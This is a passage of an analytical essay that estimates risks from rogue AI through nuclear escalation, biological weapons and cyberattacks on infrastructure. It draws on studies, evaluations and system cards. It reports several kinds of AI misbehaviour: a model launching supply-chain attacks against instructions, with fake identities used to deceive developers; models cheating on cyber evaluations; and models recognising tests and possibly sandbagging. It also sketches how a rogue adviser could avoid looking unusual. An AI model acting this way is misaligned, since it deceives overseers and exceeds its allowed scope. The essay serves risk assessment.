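Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler design with far more data. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

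In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

This rate is for single answers, whereas Payne's 95% is the share of games that included nuclear use at least once. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%, so the number of decisions may explain much of the difference, and an opponent that also escalates could explain the rest. A low rate for single answers is therefore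 weak evidence that an AI would be safe advising a government throughout a long crisis.

The models' answers also varied between runs, with all five runs of an escalation prompt giving the same answer only 43% of the time. For 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies, and the models sometimes referred to them.

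Like Payne, the researchers had no human answers for comparison. The list of options also limited the study, since a real adviser could suggest private talks or ask for more information. For a sample of prompts, the researchers let the models reject all the options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which included anything nuclear.

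The two studies are only indirectly relevant to rogue AI, since neither shows that an AI would try to start a nuclear war. If a normal model sometimes recommends a nuclear threat and sometimes doesn't, officials can't easily tell a malicious recommendation from an ordinary one. A rogue AI adviser could therefore push for escalation occasionally without looking unusual. Officials could make this harder by asking the same question many times, or by asking several different models, provided the models weren't all copies of the rogue one.

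### Pathway models

A pathway model breaks a disaster into steps, each with an estimated probability. Maas and colleagues describe attempts to do this for nuclear war by combining the frequency of past close calls with expert estimates of what might follow one. They call the results imperfect and extremely uncertain, because an all-out nuclear war has never happened.

Suppose an AI has an independent 20% chance of having each of RAND's four necessary abilities. Its chance of having all four is 0.16%. If killing ten million people takes only the two that clearly still matter (some control over physical systems, and the ability to persuade people and stay hidden), the same AI's chance of having both is 4%, which is 25 times higher.

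The 20% is invented, however, and the answer depends heavily on it. If experts could say only that each chance lies between 5% and 50%, the estimate for all four abilities could be anywhere from 0.000625% to 6.25%, a 10,000-fold difference. For two abilities the range is 0.25% to 25%, which is still too wide to guide a decision about how much to spend on prevention.

Pathway models are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting disasters. Every RAND scenario involves persuading people and avoiding detection, so better detection of rogue AIs would help against all of them. Independent warning sensors, by contrast, protect against only one nuclear route. These comparisons can hold even when a model's probabilities are little better than guesses, as long as its steps are right. If the AI finds a route that skips a step, the model's estimate of the danger will be too low.

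### Asking 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

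This is the source of the 21.5% estimate for dangerous AI capabilities that Axios reported. Its 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only the variation among experts, not the chance that experts as a group are wrong. The experts gave 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misaligned AI. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the three estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 9%. The experts evidently thought that modest efforts could remove nearly half of the risk, though nobody asked them which precautions would work.

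None of these numbers is specific to rogue AI. The dangerous capabilities category includes harm from human misuse, misaligned AI and simple failure, and it overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks. Financial losses alone could count as catastrophic, so many of the experts may have been thinking of an expensive cyberattack rather than mass death.

The estimates also can't be combined into a single probability. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated.

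The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. However, at least one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the experts'.

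The Delphi method is good at clearing up misunderstandings, because experts who read a question differently can see this and revise their answers. But it can't supply evidence that nobody has. When 272 experts have all read the same few studies, their answers aren't 272 independent pieces of information. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, for which there is no record to learn from. Experts can't find out through more discussion whether an AI can guide a novice through laboratory work or break into a well-defended power company. Researchers can learn much more about both by running experiments.

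## Experiments and tests on biological weapons capability

The practical laboratory skills that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme lacked are a form of *tacit knowledge*, which people often can't put into words. A beginner who has read exactly how to measure a tiny volume of liquid may still contaminate the sample without noticing.

A rogue AI could not do physical laboratory work itself, so it would need recruited helpers, a contracted laboratory or automated equipment. Recruits might follow instructions, but most would have no laboratory experience. A commercial laboratory has skilled staff, but they can ask what the work is for and refuse to do it. In some automated laboratories, robots run experiments for clients. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026 that such laboratories were starting to reduce the need for hands-on skill, but that tasks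 such as making proteins still took too many steps to automate fully.

The recruited novice is the easiest of these cases to study, because researchers can put volunteers in a laboratory and give only half of them access to an AI.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

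The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without AI (6.6%) completed. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI), though this could also be due to chance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger (80% compared with 63%) and statistically significant.

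So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence about the core sequence. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

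If 20% of novices could do a task without AI, the bottom of the interval implies that AI would reduce this to about 15%, perhaps by giving bad advice. The central estimate implies an increase to 28%, and the top of the interval an increase to about 52%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%. A tenfold improvement on the average task looks very unlikely, at least for these models and these users, but the results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances.

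An interval for one task also doesn't measure AI's effect on a long project, where gains at each step could compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by about 5.4. The trial's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3, which shows no sign of compounding, but only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could hardly have detected any.

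The novices with AI tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people were counted at every step, so a few good participants could raise many of the figures. Still, it suggests that AI makes it easier to get started, and people who get further in eight weeks might finish if given sixteen.

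### From volunteers to a rogue AI's recruits

A rogue AI without expert helpers would have to guide unskilled people, which is the arrangement the trial tested. The trial is therefore more relevant to rogue AI than most misuse research is. However, its conditions differed from those a rogue AI would face, and some of the differences suggest that it overstates the risk while others suggest that it understates it.

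| In the trial | For a rogue AI | What the trial does to the estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials | It would have to obtain both without attracting attention | Overstates it |
| The tasks were separate, and some were simpler than real work | Its helpers would have to complete one connected project | Overstates it |
| Participants could work openly | Its helpers might have to hide what they were doing | Overstates it |
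| The models dated from mid-2025 | It might be much more capable | Understates it |
| The novice decided when to ask for help | It could plan the work and direct each step | Understates it |
| The work stopped after eight weeks | It could continue for as long as it stayed hidden | Understates it |
| The models ran without safety classifiers | It would also have none | Makes no difference |

The age of the models is a serious limitation. Participants did most of their work before OpenAI released GPT-5, which became available to them only about two weeks before the end. Anthropic's strongest model at the start was Claude Opus 4, which the company has since replaced several times. There seems to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026, so the best direct evidence on novices is more than a year out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case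 estimate.

Whether the AI or the person directs the work may matter as much as the model. The volunteers in the trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to examine. A rogue AI could ask its helper for a photograph at every stage. However, volunteers who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Extra advice may not help much, or people may have asked for more help when their work was going badly.

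A 5% completion rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can try with many people. If each novice independently has a 5.2% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 completes the sequence is about two in three. This isn't due to AI, since novices without it completed the sequence at about the same rate. Completing a few exercises in a laboratory someone else set up also falls far short of making a weapon, and 20 people working in secret are much easier to discover than one.

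### Why written tests give a different answer

By 2023, AI models had near-perfect scores on some multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge. In spring 2025, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, introduced a harder test called the Virology Capabilities Test. It asks about problems that come up in practical laboratory work, and some questions include images. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

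These results are from 2025, and o3 is now an old model. But o3 was one of the models that participants in the trial could use, so the same AI outperformed virologists on a written test and made little difference to novices in a laboratory. The difference in results must come mostly from what the two kinds of test measure.

In the written test, an AI answers a precise question that an expert has written in technical language. A novice may not know which detail matters or what to ask next. The test also ends with the answer, whereas someone in a laboratory has to act on it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if some techniques are easier to learn by copying a video than by reading.

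o3's score of 43.8% beat the experts, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. A virologist might recognise bad advice and ignore it, while a novice can't easily tell it from good advice. In one of the harder tasks, the AI models frequently gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

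The trial's results complicate the usual view that AI has all the necessary knowledge and people lack only the manual skill. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task that people had thought would depend on a practised eye, and it made errors on a task where people needed it to analyse sequences correctly. Better models could fix that kind of error without users gaining any manual skill, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer of these errors.

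Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may call knowledge tacit because it involves more separate facts than they can hold in their heads without years of experience to connect them. An AI can hold that many without the experience, which would explain how it can have tacit knowledge. If he is right, part of what experts learn in a laboratory is information that an AI could pass on. Manual skill would remain a barrier, but a lower one than tests with mid-2025 models suggest.

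### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI developers also test their own models before release, and their conclusions have become less reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

According to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model meets the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

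Anthropic (2026) now treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, because it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model has them. In June 2026, it still judged that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make biological weapons, though it was uncertain about this too.

By October, Anthropic had placed even Claude Haiku 5.5, which it describes as its most capable small model, in the CB-1 group, based on automated tests alone. This matters for rogue AI because if a small model can give the same help with known weapons as a very large one, an escaped copy would need fewer chips and could run undetected in more places.

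The CB-1 threshold covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and includes weapons that don't spread from person to person, so a CB-1 judgement doesn't mean that a model could help to kill ten million people. The threshold is also about helping people who want a weapon. A rogue AI's helpers might not want one, or might leave once they understood what they were making.

### Mythos 5 and the wording of CB-2

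Anthropic's most powerful models come in two versions. Fable has strict safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions for organisations Anthropic has vetted. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

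Those two statements are hard to reconcile, partly because the wording of CB-2 changed. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains. It now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, which found the new wording in the documentation for an earlier model. But Mythos 5 might well have met the old version. By August, Anthropic was saying that its models may significantly help relevant attackers and still fall below the threshold.

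The change looks like a loosening to anyone worried about a hostile government or a well-funded group, since help can be dangerous long before it replaces an expert. The new wording happens to fit a rogue AI better. Without experts working for it, such an AI would have to supply the expertise itself, and CB-2 now depends on whether an AI can do that.

Anthropic has kept answering no. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, says so "with some uncertainty". Experts who tested that model found that it was weak at coming up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses and that it made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. An AI working through novices would have to catch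 such errors itself.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reached the same conclusion about CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from its tests. In one exercise, teams used the model on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and in another on a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without it. But no report from any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

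The AI saves experts a lot of time but doesn't yet give them a plan that works. The estimates of time saved are rough because they come from graders and participants rather than from a comparison group. The feasibility score is a better guide to whether an AI could replace an expert, and it is low. Among other problems, Mythos 5.2 overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work.

### Whether the tests measure real risk

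Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2 but objects that nobody has said what score would reach it. Each model does a little better than the last, the company judges that the improvement isn't enough, and the same thing happens with the next model. He isn't convinced that this method would give warning before a model overcomes the weaknesses.

This criticism is strong because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer and has already changed the question once. A fixed target, such as a feasibility score agreed before testing, would help, but only to the extent that the test reflects a real attack. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company acknowledged that it was unsure how help measured in an evaluation translates into help in the real world. One reason is that governments keep much of what they know about possible attackers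 secret.

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, far too few to show what usually prevents them. If the main obstacle is lack of knowledge, an AI that supplies knowledge is very dangerous, but if it is something else, an AI's better test scores may mean little.

There is some reason to think that something other than skill limits biological attacks. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any biologist has ever attacked anyone. As Batalis says, having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it. Like Sotala's point about values, this is more reassuring about a rogue AI's helpers than about the AI itself. A skilled biologist would be much more useful to the AI than a novice, but also more likely to work out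 what the project was for.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Expert tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fit this view. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused beginners with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic advice. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That wording does not establish whether the scientists intended harm.

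Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that it was being evaluated, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. For misuse, this matters mainly because a model might refuse during a test and help afterwards. The problem is worse for rogue AI, because a rogue model could deliberately do badly to hide its abilities. A low biology score is weak evidence about such a model unless the testers can tell that it was trying.

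The evidence suggests that lack of knowledge is no longer much of a barrier to known weapons for people who already have laboratory skills. It remains a barrier to new weapons, because models are still poor at judging which ideas would work. Production is harder to assess. The mid-2025 trial found little improvement in what novices could make, and nobody has published an equivalent trial for current models. The 2025 trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a rogue AI would have to do.

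### Defences that a rogue AI could leave behind

Developers rely heavily on classifiers and customer vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a different model. These measures make misuse harder, but they wouldn't restrain an escaped copy of the model.

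Classifiers can also fail inside the company that runs them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the records and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, nobody noticed the failure for eleven months, and the company now thinks other similar problems are more likely to exist.

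David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of an AI's training data altogether. A rogue copy that escaped would then lack this knowledge wherever it ran, though it might be able to look some of it up. The model would also be less useful for medical research, but Manheim suspects the tradeoff is worthwhile.

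### Defences in the physical world

A biological attack requires physical steps outside the computer, which give other people a chance to stop it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking them against databases of dangerous sequences and confirming who the customer is and why they want the material. This synthesis screening applies whether a person or an AI planned the attack, and an AI would have trouble passing an identity check because it has no legal identity. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require screening in the United States. Manheim and Batalis both think that basic biosecurity measures such as screening would do more good than measures aimed at AI.

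If prevention fails, the outcome depends on how soon someone notices the outbreak. Suppose infections double every five days. A surveillance system that detects it 15 days earlier lets the response begin when one-eighth as many people are infected, so tracing and isolating them is far more likely to work.

Vaccines can protect people even after a disease has spread widely, but they take time. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, but the disease had already killed more than a million people. If a vaccine already exists, the delay would be mainly in production and distribution. A new disease would require research first, which is one reason the CB-2 threshold matters.

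None of these defences has to be perfect. Götting favours the Swiss cheese model, in which several layers, each with holes, together stop most of what gets through any one of them. The arithmetic of epidemics supports this. If each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, the epidemic grows. A measure that prevents 30% of infections reduces this number to 1.75, and a second equally good measure reduces it to about 1.2, so the epidemic still grows. It takes a third, which reduces the number to about 0.86, to make the epidemic shrink.

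By the same arithmetic, losing one layer can be enough to let an epidemic grow. In 2025, the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of US Department of Health and Human Services staff. According to Transformer, this dramatically reduced the capacity of the agencies responsible for disease control, medicines and medical research. On Sotala's account, an AI becomes dangerous when its abilities exceed the existing defences, so cuts like these could bring that point closer even if AI models stopped improving.

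## Tests of AI cyberattacks and what they imply for infrastructure

A cyberattack needs none of the laboratory work that a biological weapon requires. An AI can plan one, carry it out and correct its mistakes over the internet, so this is the route on which it would depend least on human helpers. It's much less clear that a cyberattack could kill ten million people.

### From office computers to machinery

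Power stations, waterworks and pipelines run on *operational technology*, meaning computers that control physical equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* notes that such systems can harm people or property, and gives dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic as examples.

An attacker who starts in a company's offices has to get through several stages to do lasting physical harm:

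1. gain control of the office network;
2. cross into the network that runs the machinery, which a careful company keeps separate;
3. work out what the equipment does and how it will respond;
4. make it do something harmful that neither the operators nor the safety devices stop;
5. keep it out of action while people try to repair it.

To threaten a whole country, the attacker would have to do this at many sites at about the same time.

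The first stage is the easiest for an AI to learn, because offices everywhere use much the same software and people have written a great deal about it. Plants differ far more from one another, their equipment may be decades old, and only the staff may know how the parts interact. Mistakes are also more serious for the attacker, since a safety device may shut the plant down and prompt engineers to investigate. Some protections are purely mechanical, so no command sent over a network can override them.

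Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that only a handful of attackers reach the machinery, and that whether they can break it depends on how well they understand it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". This is reassuring only while the knowledge is scarce, and AI could make it more common. Simple disruption also takes less knowledge than controlled damage. In one case, an attacker locked a food plant's operators out of managing their control system.

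Attackers have already used AI against organisations that run infrastructure. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, someone using commercial AI models attacked nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, and the targets included the water utility that serves Monterrey. However, an attack on a utility does not necessarily give the attacker control of its pumps.

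### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far AI models can get in attacking simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

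AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

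Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and from about 26% to 88% for 6, so the newer version's lead could be due to chance. If the lead is real, it may reflect only a small gain in skill. On an attack with 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time finishes 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 98.4% of the time finishes 60%. On an attack twice as long, the same models would finish about 9% and 36%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but completion rates on long attacks can still rise very quickly.

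AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, matters more for infrastructure because it focuses on operational technology. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An AI can therefore sometimes complete an attack on industrial controls at a simulated, undefended site.

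In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network. The networks are small, with no staff looking for intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, it might lose access the first time someone noticed it. But the tests may understate what models can do, because AISI limited how much text each model could process per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

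### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

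Two OpenAI models solved it within the year.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
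| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a technical fault cut short one more) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A run typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. A rogue AI would have to pay for computing power in some other way, but cost seems unlikely to limit how often it could try.

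The result has several weaknesses. AISI acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login details. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had also switched off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. Models may also cheat, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

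Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

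Zero Energy contains no pumps or turbines, and the models' goal was to control the company's research systems. Their success is strong evidence about the first stage of an attack on infrastructure but little evidence about the last three.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out when a model's dangerous capabilities, including cyber ability, call for special protection. Its most serious level is Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains what this level means for GPT-6 Astra. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

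On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By the time it released the model on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level, and had strengthened its protections.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

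The security company Irregular tested Astra against real commercial software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model improved substantially on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none in the top category, Elite.

A model can be rated Critical even if it doesn't understand how a power station works and couldn't keep one out of action, so the rating is not a forecast of catastrophe. The rating also covers only what a model can do, and a model may never use that ability against its developer's wishes.

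### An attack that nobody requested

Before Astra's public release, AISI gave it and other models a simulated security test to see whether they would attack software outside the test's limits. The results were published in September 2026. AISI was particularly interested in *supply-chain attacks*, which compromise software that other organisations install, so one successful attack can reach all of them. The faulty update of July 2024 showed how widely one supplier's mistake can spread.

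GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this behaviour. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

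This doesn't show that Astra wanted to cause harm. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An employee who did the same would be showing very bad judgement, but not necessarily malice. But an AI can go rogue without malice, and the developers' systems would be just as compromised.

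AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and therefore acted differently, perhaps more recklessly. But after reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Several real breaches by AI agents in 2026 support that concern.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore break rules less often overall and still be more likely to carry out a serious attack in one kind of situation. The likelihood of that attack matters more for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

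### AI agents built for war

A military might train an AI model to attack infrastructure, whereas companies try to stop their models from doing so. *Military AI Cyber Agents Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that autonomous AI cyberweapons are technically feasible, and that international rivalry and the nature of cyberspace make them a catastrophic risk. The paper proposes political measures, defensive AI, and "analogue" resilience, meaning ways to keep essential services running without computers.

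The 2026 tests greatly strengthen the feasibility claim, at least for breaking into networks. Rivalry could plausibly lead states to build these weapons, since each government may fear that its enemies will do so first. Software is easy to copy and crosses borders quickly, and victims often can't tell who sent it. A state might therefore deploy an agent that it couldn't reliably recall.

An agent that a state built to attack infrastructure would fit the idea of narrow leverage unusually well, because it could be mediocre at everything else. Its makers might also have given it stolen access, private knowledge of particular plants and the ability to survive attempts to remove it. If it went beyond its orders, it would start with resources that an escaped commercial model would have to gather for itself. However, much of the danger would then come from the state's programme, so the scenario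 is weaker evidence about a rogue AI that has no such help.

The argument also has to get from damaged infrastructure to mass death, and this is its weakest step.

### How an outage could kill ten million people

A power cut kills people mainly by stopping other things that rely on electricity. The number of deaths depends on how long the cut lasts, how large an area it covers and what people can use instead. The table gives a rough idea of the toll.

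| Length of outage | Main dangers | What people can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Accidents, failure of medical equipment at home | Batteries, hospital generators |
| Days | Loss of running water, heating or cooling | Stored fuel, bottled water, shelters |
| Weeks | Shortages of food and medicine, untreated sewage | Rationing, deliveries from places that still have power |
| Months | Hunger and epidemics | Evacuation, foreign aid, rebuilding |

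Puerto Rico is a useful test of how deadly a long outage can be. Hurricane Maria knocked out the island's entire grid in September 2017, and it took about eleven months to restore power to everyone. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, or roughly 0.09% of the population of about 3.3 million. At that rate, an outage would have to affect about 11 billion people, more than the world's population, to kill ten million.

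The comparison with Puerto Rico overstates the danger in one respect, because the storm destroyed homes and roads as well as power lines. But it understates the danger in another, because Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and food from places that still had electricity, and many people left. If the power failed across a continent, there might be nobody nearby with enough to spare. The death rate could then climb steeply once stocks ran out, since everyone would run out at about the same time. To kill 10 million people, an outage would have to affect a billion people if 1% of them died, or 100 million if 10% died.

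To cause a catastrophe, an attack on a grid would probably have to last for weeks or months and cover at least one very large country. Power was back within hours after both attacks in Ukraine, so a rogue AI would have to cause a far longer and more widespread outage than a well-resourced team of human attackers did.

How long an AI could keep infrastructure down depends on how fast it can disable restored sites and how fast engineers can repair them. Suppose an attack stops 1,000 sites and engineers can restore 50 a day. Without further attacks, recovery takes 20 days. If the AI can stop 30 restored sites a day, net progress falls to 20 a day and recovery takes 50 days. If it can stop 50 a day, recovery never finishes.

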